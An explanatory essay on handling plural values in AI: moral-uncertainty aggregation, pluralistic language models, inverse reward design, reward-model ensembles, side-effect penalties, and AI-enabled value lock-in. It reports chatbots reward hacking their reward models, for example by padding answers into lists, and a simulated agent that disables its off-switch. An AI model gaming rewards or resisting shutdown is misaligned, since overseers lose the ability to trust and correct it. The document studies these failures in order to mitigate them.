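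Weighted sums can also give extreme theories too much power. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone with very little confidence in this theory might still have to organise her life around insects, because there are so many of them. In an AI system, one component whose numbers were carelessly set too high could dominate all the others. But a weighted sum may give nothing to small minorities without such high stakes.

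### A parliament of values

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed an alternative in which the chooser imagines a parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Bostrom (2009) called an early version "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord later worked out a more specific version, in which the delegates believe that a lottery will decide each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even delegates in a large majority then have a reason to compromise, because a small party's favourite could win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk of choosing something that hardly anyone supported.

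In the mineshaft case, each view gets half the delegates. If they don't compromise, the lottery gives an average of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft gives 16 and 7.75, so both sides should agree to it. They don't need a common scale, because each side compares outcomes only by its own standard. An extreme theory gets no extra delegates for assigning higher stakes, though its delegates can trade votes on minor questions for support on the ones they care about most.

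The parliament can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose one third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. If the parliament compares two options at a time, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect, but one that is nearly unavoidable for a method that limits extreme theories. The delegates could avoid the inconsistency by settling every future decision at once, but that would be far too complicated. Real parliaments also offer no universally accepted set of rules to copy.

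### Bargaining between values

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate and the vote with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. The chooser picks the option that maximises

product over all theories i of (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the option's score on theory i, pᵢ is her confidence in that theory, and dᵢ is the score if the theories don't agree. Changing a theory's scale multiplies every option's product by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the mineshaft case, with d set to zero, multiplying the two scores gives 100 for blocking either shaft and 124 for blocking neither. Equal confidence in the two theories doesn't change this order, so the formula also recommends blocking neither.

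Bargaining tends to leave more for minorities than a weighted sum does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two theories and three options. The first option scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, the second scores 0 and 1, and the third, a compromise, scores 0.7 on both. The table extends their example to unequal confidence in the two theories, with d at zero and random mixtures of the options allowed.

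| Confidence in the favoured theory | Scores under a weighted sum (favoured, other) | Scores under bargaining (favoured, other) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| 80% | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.47 |
| 90% | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.23 |

The parliament is less predictable here. With 80% of the delegates on one side and no deal, a lottery would give the majority an average score of 0.8 and the minority 0.2. Both sides could do better by dividing their votes between the majority's favourite and the compromise. But several different splits would benefit both, and in the final count the minority gets 0.7 if most votes go to the compromise and nothing if most go to the majority's favourite.

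The formula's weak point is d, because moral theories don't really bargain and nobody knows what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the worst available score on each theory, the average result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or the result of doing nothing. A poor choice of d can let an extreme theory dominate again. Suppose the chooser has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and each theory scores its preferred option 1 and the other option 0. If disagreement scores −1,000 on the likely theory and 0 on the unlikely one, the formula picks the unlikely theory's option, because failing to agree would be so bad on the likely theory that it has almost no bargaining power.

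The result also depends on whether the chooser considers decisions separately. In another of their examples, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is torn between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing does. If she bargains between the theories over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her average score in the example is 0 on both theories. If she considers the decisions together, she lets the two die and donates to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both. An AI system that considered millions of small decisions separately could miss many compromises like this.

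Bargaining also treats a coin toss as equivalent to a real split when value is proportional to resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin and give everything to one cause. Under the square-root rule, the formula ranks a real split above a coin toss, so this result also depends on how value grows with resources.

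The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favors a version of the weighted sum, but the published version calls the choice an open question. For a programmer, the weighted sum is explicit and consistent across decisions, but it needs limits like the one on U₂ to keep a single component from dominating.

### Pluralism in language models

Developers of today's chatbots also have to deal with disagreement among users. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three ways a language model can be pluralistic.

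An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers could survey people, group similar answers, and check how many groups a model's response covers. A low threshold for what counts as reasonable may make a fringe claim look as well supported as the mainstream view.

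A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or school of philosophy. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may reduce a varied group to a stereotype.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the model also reproduces the population's harmful opinions, and it is not obvious which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

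Suppose 70% of a population think that eating meat is permissible, 25% think it is wrong and 5% think it is permissible only if the animal was hunted. An Overton pluralistic model describes all three positions, if 5% is enough support to count. A steerable model argues for whichever position the user selects. A distributional model calls eating meat permissible in about 70% of its answers, so a single user may never see the other views.

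Most of Sorensen and colleagues' reasons for pluralism concern fairness or usefulness. They want systems to serve people with different values, and they object to treating disagreement as noise around an average preference. These reasons would still apply if someone proved which moral theory was true, because people would still disagree and still need help with their own projects. Sorensen and colleagues also claim that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. This reason concerns uncertainty, because better deliberation gives people who are unsure of the answer a better chance of finding it.

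The weight a view gets can depend on whether the aim is to represent people fairly or to allow for moral uncertainty. If 2% of people hold a view that the developers think has a 30% chance of being correct, a system that represents the population gives it a weight of 2%, while one that hedges against moral error should give it much more. A chatbot that describes many views may still have been trained towards a single goal, such as high ratings from users, so describing those views doesn't protect anyone if the goal is wrong. Training with several reward models comes closer to Bostrom's proposal.

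Sorensen and colleagues also describe "jury" benchmarks, which model each person's rating of an answer and then combine the ratings. Suppose three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The ordinary average is higher for the divisive answer (6.3 against 5.7). The geometric mean, the cube root of the ratings' product, is higher for the broadly acceptable one (5.6 against 4.3). The geometric mean is the Nash bargaining formula with equal weights and d set to zero. Choosing between the two averages means deciding how much a dissatisfied minority should count.

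### What happened when developers aligned models

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether alignment training makes models less representative. Several language models answered multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-question personality test, both before and after training to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers compared the distribution of the models' answers with that of people's answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They averaged the results over five prompts.

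| Model | Distance from US opinion, before → after | Distance from human personality answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 (13B) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

After alignment, nearly every model moved further from the human answers, and comparisons with Japan and Germany showed the same pattern. The distance between Japanese and American opinion was 0.26, so even before alignment these models were further from American opinion than Japanese people were. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about the GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm that the "after" model was built from the "before" model.

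The training methods suggest an explanation. If 60% of writers give one answer and 40% give another, a model trained to predict text does best by matching those proportions. A model trained to earn high ratings may do best by always giving the more popular answer. Consistent with this, the aligned models concentrated their answers on fewer choices.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not describe current systems. The results also cover only distributional pluralism. A model that always picks the same survey answer might still explain every major view when a user asks for them, and a customer-service chatbot shouldn't vary its answers to match public opinion.

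### Who answers for a mixture?

Giving a system several values may also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what it does. When a system has one stated goal, outsiders can compare its behaviour with that goal and blame the people who chose it, but the developers of a system with ten goals can defend almost any action by pointing to whichever goal the action served.

That objection is strong against a vague list of values, but less strong against a mixture with published components and weights, because whoever chose the weights can be asked to defend them. A single score may also combine several values. Sorensen and colleagues note that developers often combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one measure of human preference, which leaves the trade-off between them implicit. They recommend measuring each goal separately and stating any formula that combines them. Outsiders can then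 see when a system becomes both more helpful and more dangerous.

The parliament would be harder to audit because an inspector would have to reconstruct what imaginary delegates would have agreed to, and two honest inspectors could reach different answers. Bargaining is easier to check once the developers publish their confidence levels, scores and choice of d, but they would still have to justify d, which can matter more than the confidence levels.

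## Does keeping several candidate goals make trained AI systems safer?

Most developers try to give an AI system their chosen values by training it on examples, but the examples often fit more than one goal. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It could get every photograph right by learning to recognise either the animals or just the backgrounds, and the difference would appear only when it saw a cow on sand. Real data can have the same flaw. In one set of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin tube in the chest to treat it, so a program could score well by looking for tubes and then miss untreated patients.

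More photographs of cows on grass would not show whether the program had learned to recognize cows or grass, and neither would testing it on new photographs of the same kind. Machine-learning researchers call such data "underspecified". Training normally produces just one of the rules that fit the data, often the simplest, with no sign that there were others. Developers can instead keep several candidate rules and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

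### Treating a stated goal as evidence

The same problem arises when somebody writes the goal down. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behavior. Her training maps have no lava, so she doesn't think to mention it, and the rule works on those maps. On a map with lava, a robot that takes the rule literally may drive into the lava.

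Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written rule as evidence of what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that

P(written rule | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is how well a robot following the written rule serves the true goal on the training maps, and β is how good Alice is at writing rules. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from her rule to the goals she might have had. The training maps have no lava, so V is the same whether her true goal treats lava as terrible or harmless. If the two goals were equally plausible before she wrote the rule, they are still equally plausible afterwards.

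Suppose the robot can cross the lava or take a longer route on dirt, and three goals are equally likely. The scores are invented.

| True goal | Cross the lava | Stay on dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is good | 16 | 8 |
| Lava doesn't matter | 10 | 8 |
| Lava is bad | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 4 | 8 |

A robot that maximises the average of its candidate goals drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to pursuing a single goal, the mean of all the candidates, so the robot ignores the uncertainty it has estimated. Their robot stays on dirt because it chooses the route with the best worst case across the candidates. Keeping the candidates separate could also help a robot that maximises the average if it could ask Alice about lava before setting off.

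Worst-case planning requires the candidate goals' scores to share a reference point. If we subtract 12 from both scores in the first row, the lava still scores 8 points higher than the dirt under that goal. But the worst case for the dirt drops to −4, while the worst case for the lava stays at 4, so the robot now crosses the lava. In preliminary tests, the researchers got the best results when typical behaviour on the training maps scored the same under every candidate goal, much as the dirt route scores 8 under every goal in the table.

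They then simulated test maps that were 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate detector for each terrain, and did about as well with only raw sensor readings. It did worse when Alice's rule scored the output of a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to use the raw readings to find goals that would explain behaviour planned on the classified map. This was harder than when her rule used the raw readings directly. The method can also fail if none of the candidates is close to the true goal. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, because the table would be the same if the unknown terrain were covered in gold.

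### Finding out which candidate is right

Constant caution makes a system less useful, so developers would do better to find out which candidate is right. Lee and colleagues do this in two stages. They first train a neural network with several "heads", which make separate predictions. Every head learns to classify the labelled training photographs correctly. Training also pushes the heads' predictions about unlabelled photographs from the new setting towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because a head that reversed all of another's answers would still depend on the same feature.

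In the second stage, a person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of them right.

In one test, the training photographs showed waterbirds only over water and land birds only over land. The next table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
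|---|---|
| Two models trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two models trained independently, then a choice using labels | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to differ, then a choice using labels | 82.4% |

The labels barely helped with the independent models, probably because both relied on the background, so there was no better model to switch to. When the heads differed, using four labels beat two other methods that used 128. But on photographs of celebrities, Lee and colleagues' method reached 55% on the hardest group, below the 81% reached by a rival method that needed extra labels to adjust its settings. Without those labels, the rival method reached 41%.

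These experiments tested classifiers, not systems that act in the world. The method also requires examples from the new setting and someone who can label them correctly. A developer can easily photograph a cow in a desert, but it is much harder to collect examples of how a system behaves when it has more power than any earlier system. If the first example is a disaster, labeling it will not undo the harm.

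### Scoring answers with several reward models

Developers often train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem known as "overoptimisation".

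An ensemble of reward models can catch mistakes that only some of its members make. Suppose three reward models, like the three jurors earlier, give answer X scores of 9, 9 and 1, and answer Y scores of 6, 6 and 5.

| Rule for combining scores | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.33 | 5.67 | X |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | Y |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.78 | 5.56 | Y |

A juror's score of 1 meant that somebody disliked the answer, but a reward model's score of 1 only suggests that at least one model is wrong. If X is off-topic and the first two models scored it too high, Y is the right choice. If the third model is wrong, using the minimum score rejects X, the better answer.

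Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a reward model's score and β is now a measure of how much disagreement the developers tolerate. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of its series expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With the scores above, the full formula picks Y if β is below about 11.

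### What the ensemble experiments found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. Instead of paying human judges, they used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to label the training comparisons for the five smaller models and later to score the results. The five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in random details of their later training. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version in which they made 25% of the labels wrong.

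In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and an ensemble of reward models chose the answer it scored highest. Ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over the average single reward model when no labels were wrong, and by about 75% when some were. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. Those that used the mean score did show it when some labels were wrong, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average.

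In other tests, the researchers used the scores to train the language model itself. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and eliminated it when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger to prevent overoptimisation, and this larger penalty made the results noticeably worse.

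Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which set its starting parameters and the sample of text it learned from. They then made five reward models from each version. On ordinary test data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

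Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's top-scoring answers. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward models used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

A larger reward model judged these contests. It was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it might have shared some of their errors. A second judge that was not trained on those comparisons also favoured ensembles, but it found more reward hacking.

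In these experiments, using different reward models mattered more than combining their scores cautiously. Taking the mean score was usually among the best rules, while taking the minimum did worse overall, so the minimum isn't always the safer default. The cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. That may help explain why they did so well for Coste and colleagues, whose main results came from even smaller models, some trained on noisy labels.

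Ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

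Suppose answer Z is a padded list that people would rate 3, but the reward models give it 9, 9 and 8. All three rules in the earlier table pick Z over X and Y. Adding more reward models doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. Training also makes such answers more common, because it rewards any style that all the models overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can measure uncertainty well when two answers are close, but often underestimate it for answers very unlike the training data, where every model may make the same error.

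### Cheaper ways to measure doubt

The reward models in these ensembles had at most 3 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to today's much larger models. Pretraining a very large model five times would also be extremely expensive. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes even ordinary ensembles as too expensive for training large language models and proposes a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty about each answer. It also explains that training can magnify errors when it compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers. If one confusing answer mistakenly gets a very high score, training strongly encourages more like it.

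Another way to save money is to let the members of an ensemble share most of their parts. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one model with 1.3 billion parameters three scoring heads and found less overoptimisation than with standard training. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members differed in small add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in their final layer. But judging by Eisenstein's results, members that share more parts probably share more mistakes too, so sharing may reduce the diversity that made ensembles useful.

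*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each answer's score before choosing the best. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. An ensemble's disagreement fails this condition for answer Z because all the members confidently agree about it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where human annotators disagree as well as where an ensemble does, treating both kinds of disagreement as uncertainty. This is reasonable if the annotators are unsure about a fact. But if they disagree because they have different values, the system may learn to avoid every answer that some people like and others don't, which would serve those people poorly.

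The 2023 diagnosis has held up better than any one remedy. *Scalable Ensembling* reproduced overoptimisation in 2024, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 still start from the problem that training leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They haven't settled on a single measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing reward models on accuracy and on whether their uncertainty estimates match their actual errors. That is a better test than counting the members of an ensemble, although a model can pass it on familiar data and still be overconfident about the unfamiliar answers that training produces.

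### Keeping other goals achievable

Developers can also try to limit the damage that a system does while it has the wrong goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe a factory robot with a badly written reward function. The designers can correct the function, but if the robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals. The penalised reward for action a in situation s is

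R(s, a) − λ × (sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)).

R is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the reward the robot could collect on goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The denominator puts the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a crate blocks a robot's path and λ is 1. The robot can push the crate into a corner, where it will stay forever, or go around it, which takes longer.

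| Action | Ordinary reward | Q for three other goals | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Push the crate | 1.0 | 4, 9, 10 | 1.0 − 7/30 = 0.77 |
| Go around | 0.9 | 10, 9.7, 10 | 0.9 − 0.3/30 = 0.89 |

The penalty makes the robot go around the crate instead of pushing it. This works even if the other goals don't include the one that the designers should have specified, because trapping a crate interferes with many different goals.

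Turner and colleagues tested this in five very small simulated worlds. They used thirty randomly generated goals by default, but found that five were enough. An ordinary system trapped a crate and ran into a person, while a version of the new method that planned several steps ahead passed all five tests, including one that required it to leave its off-switch alone.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a system that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than if somebody turned it off. A system penalised only for losses disabled the switch. But the full penalty also discourages useful gains, such as repairing a machine that was already broken.

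In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested a simplified penalty formula in SafeLife, a computer game with billions of possible states. The system earned points for creating or removing certain cells. The researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which its reward function ignored, and compared it with a system trained without the penalty.

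| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty for any change to the board prevented more side effects in the removal task. But when new cells appeared at random, the system with that penalty usually wandered around and earned no reward.

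The new method achieved these results with only one other goal, which a program derived from random exploration of the game. Turner and colleagues suspect that one is enough because destroying things makes most goals harder to achieve. Extra goals had helped in the smaller worlds, but using four or eight didn't bring the same benefit here. The experiment therefore supports preserving a system's abilities, but not using a large and varied set of goals to do it.

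### Whose options does the penalty preserve?

The formula measures what the system can do, which may differ greatly from what people can do. Suppose a warehouse robot replaces the door's lock with one that only it can open. The robot can still fetch everything it could before, so the penalty may be tiny, but the workers can no longer get in. Turner and colleagues state that their 2020 method neither assumes nor models the presence of anyone else. In the earlier tests, the system avoided running into a person and trapping the crate only because either action would have changed what the system itself could achieve.

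A defender could reply that the system's options are also people's options as long as people can redirect it. If the designers can tell the robot to open the door, nobody has permanently lost access to the warehouse. This is a good reply when the designers remain in control and care about the workers, but it doesn't help workers whom the designers ignore. Researchers have also tried to directly preserve another agent's ability to achieve its goals. To do this for people, developers would need to model what people want and can do, which is much of the difficulty they hoped to avoid.

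*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any scoring functions the developers choose, which could in principle include scores for what people are able to do. Its method also adjusts λ while the system is running. In the 2020 experiments, the system stopped moving when λ was too high. The newer method aims to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Such a limit is useful when people can repair the mistakes, but of little use when a single mistake could be permanent.

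## How many different value systems should shape the long-term future?

An AI system that does exactly what its owners want can still cause a disaster if they want the wrong things. Developers can mix several values inside one system, and a society can divide power among people who disagree.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes an early argument for tolerating such disagreement. Mill thought that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths, so they should test ways of life through "different experiments of living". He expected few of these experiments to improve on established practice, but he believed that human life would stagnate without those few. He also thought that the people behind them appear only where everyone has a good deal of freedom.

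Mill also gave three reasons not to rely on custom. Earlier generations may have had too little experience or misunderstood it. Their customs may suit most people but not an unusual person. And somebody who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing. The last reason applies even to the best possible custom, but the first two depend on uncertainty. Mill said diversity of opinion is good only until people become much better at recognising all sides of the truth.

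John Stuart Mill limited experiments in living to ones that people carry out at their own risk. In his example, a newspaper may claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. When an experiment in living fails, it mostly hurts those who chose it, and their neighbours can learn from it. But nobody can test a permanent plan for the whole of civilisation on a small scale first.

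### Waiting before irreversible decisions

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have therefore suggested that humanity postpone such plans. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a description of the idea by the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. During a "long reflection", lasting perhaps tens of thousands of years, people would work out what is ultimately valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. The benefit of waiting is quasi-option value, so it depends on people learning something that changes their decision.

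Estimates of how long this would take have fallen. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that MacAskill spoke in 2018 of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges's impression is that people in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months, because AI could do much of the thinking. He objects that AI can speed up learning, but that people's values still change at a human pace. If he is right, a reflection of a few months could leave people much better informed but with nearly the same values as before.

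In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that humanity could remove the other major risks before the long reflection begins, or keep the reflection going for 10,000 years. He also suggests that moral philosophy may need real situations to work on. Mill would probably have agreed, since his experimenters learn by living differently. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never intended the long reflection as an exact plan and still favours something close to the original idea.

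Somebody would also have to enforce the delay. An institution powerful enough to stop everyone from settling space might be powerful enough to make its own values permanent.

### How AI could lock values in

So far, no government has managed to do that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In a 2022 report, now available as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained why advanced AI might change this. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

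Governments have fallen or changed because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or their own soldiers joined a rebellion. An institution run by AGI could have leaders that never age and soldiers that never rebel. If it already dominated the world, it would have no foreign rivals, and it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent new rivals from arising.

It could also store its values very reliably. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most are corrupt is about 0.03%, and more copies reduce it further. Copying protects the values from accidents, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

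The AI systems might still change their minds as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, or ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. In an extreme case, it could ban any philosophical reasoning that might lead to new values.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storage and defence than about building AI systems that reliably keep the intended values. They argue that lock-in is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. They note, however, that small annual chances add up, so a world with a 0.1% chance of entering a permanently stable state each year would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years.

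The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, and argues in Overcoming Bias' *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* that culture determines most human values, that these have changed rapidly over the past century and a half, and that long-term stability would be unnatural. This history is good evidence about societies that depend on people who die and disagree, but weaker evidence about an institution that no longer depends on them.

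Some stability may be desirable, for example to protect basic rights or prevent a later tyrant from locking in worse values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

### Feedback between people and chatbots

Values could also narrow without anyone planning it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a group of people who gather evidence about a question and also consult a chatbot. The chatbot learns from their beliefs and repeats the combined result to them. Each person becomes more confident because she treats that result as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of her own opinion. The chatbot then learns from her greater confidence.

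Let λ₁ be how much the chatbot trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the chatbot. With N − 1 people, each trip from the people to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of the repeated evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is less than 1, the repetition fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is more than 1, the repetition grows until it swamps new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause this, where 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. But people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

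Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people, starting from opinions on a Reddit debating forum. The model also played a trusted expert who could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics they tried, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Because one model played every part, the convergence may partly reflect the model's tendencies rather than people's.

They also studied 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT. They arranged the concepts in people's messages in a tree, then measured how far apart two random concepts tended to be. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. They had enough data to examine three dates when the website switched to a new version, and the trend turned downwards at all three. Among the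 most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity suggested a decline after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred and describe their evidence as preliminary. They also measured the topics people wrote about to a chatbot, which can change without people's values changing. The study is a reason to watch for a loss of diversity, but it doesn't show that chatbots are locking in anyone's values.

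### Rare people with the right values

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many powerholders would be best for the long-term future. A powerholder is a person or group with a real share of control over how future resources are used. Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI, assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do, and that the correct values are linear, so that twice the resources produce twice the value.

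In one model, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with diverse societies of flourishing beings. Their values are correct by assumption. A few others are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Most are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about what happens elsewhere.

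These people bid for space in an auction. The easygoers drive up prices nearby, so the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy distant galaxies cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. When a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the expected value with N powerholders is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

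The term in square brackets is the chance that there is at least one bodhisattva or rival. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value is 0.09 with 1,000 powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.50 with 100,000. Adding more powerholders beyond that makes the result more predictable but doesn't raise the expected value.

With a single powerholder, the expected value equals the chance that she is a bodhisattva. A reader commenting on *Here Are The Pathways* objects that concentrated power isn't bad in itself if the AI system in charge has good values. That is true, but the system's values would need at least a 43% chance of being correct to do as well as 10,000 randomly chosen people.

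Forethought roughly guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those have the right starting intuitions. Multiplying the lowest figures gives one bodhisattva in a million people, and multiplying the highest gives one in four.

This range explains why Forethought expects the gains to grow with the logarithm of N. Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, and their rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders then adds about 0.08 to the expected value, until the gains stop at around a million powerholders.

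More rivals would change this. If 1 in 100 people were rivals and 1 in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the expected value would level off at only about 0.01 after a few hundred powerholders.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Even when most people want distant resources for themselves, they may share some weaker moral preferences. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

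Suppose each powerholder has one unit of resources. Spending it on her own projects is worth 1 to her, while each unit that anyone spends on the shared good is worth m to every powerholder. If all N powerholders fund the shared good, each gets mN, so a deal can benefit everyone only if N is more than 1/m. If m is 0.001, each powerholder would get 0.1 from a deal among a hundred, and should refuse it, but would get 10 from a deal among ten thousand.

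They would still need a way to enforce it, because a powerholder who kept her unit while the other 9,999 contributed theirs would get almost 11. Forethought therefore thinks this benefit matters most when a government or voluntary agreements can coordinate huge numbers of people. It guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, which implies that having more powerholders could bring gains until there are about a million of them.

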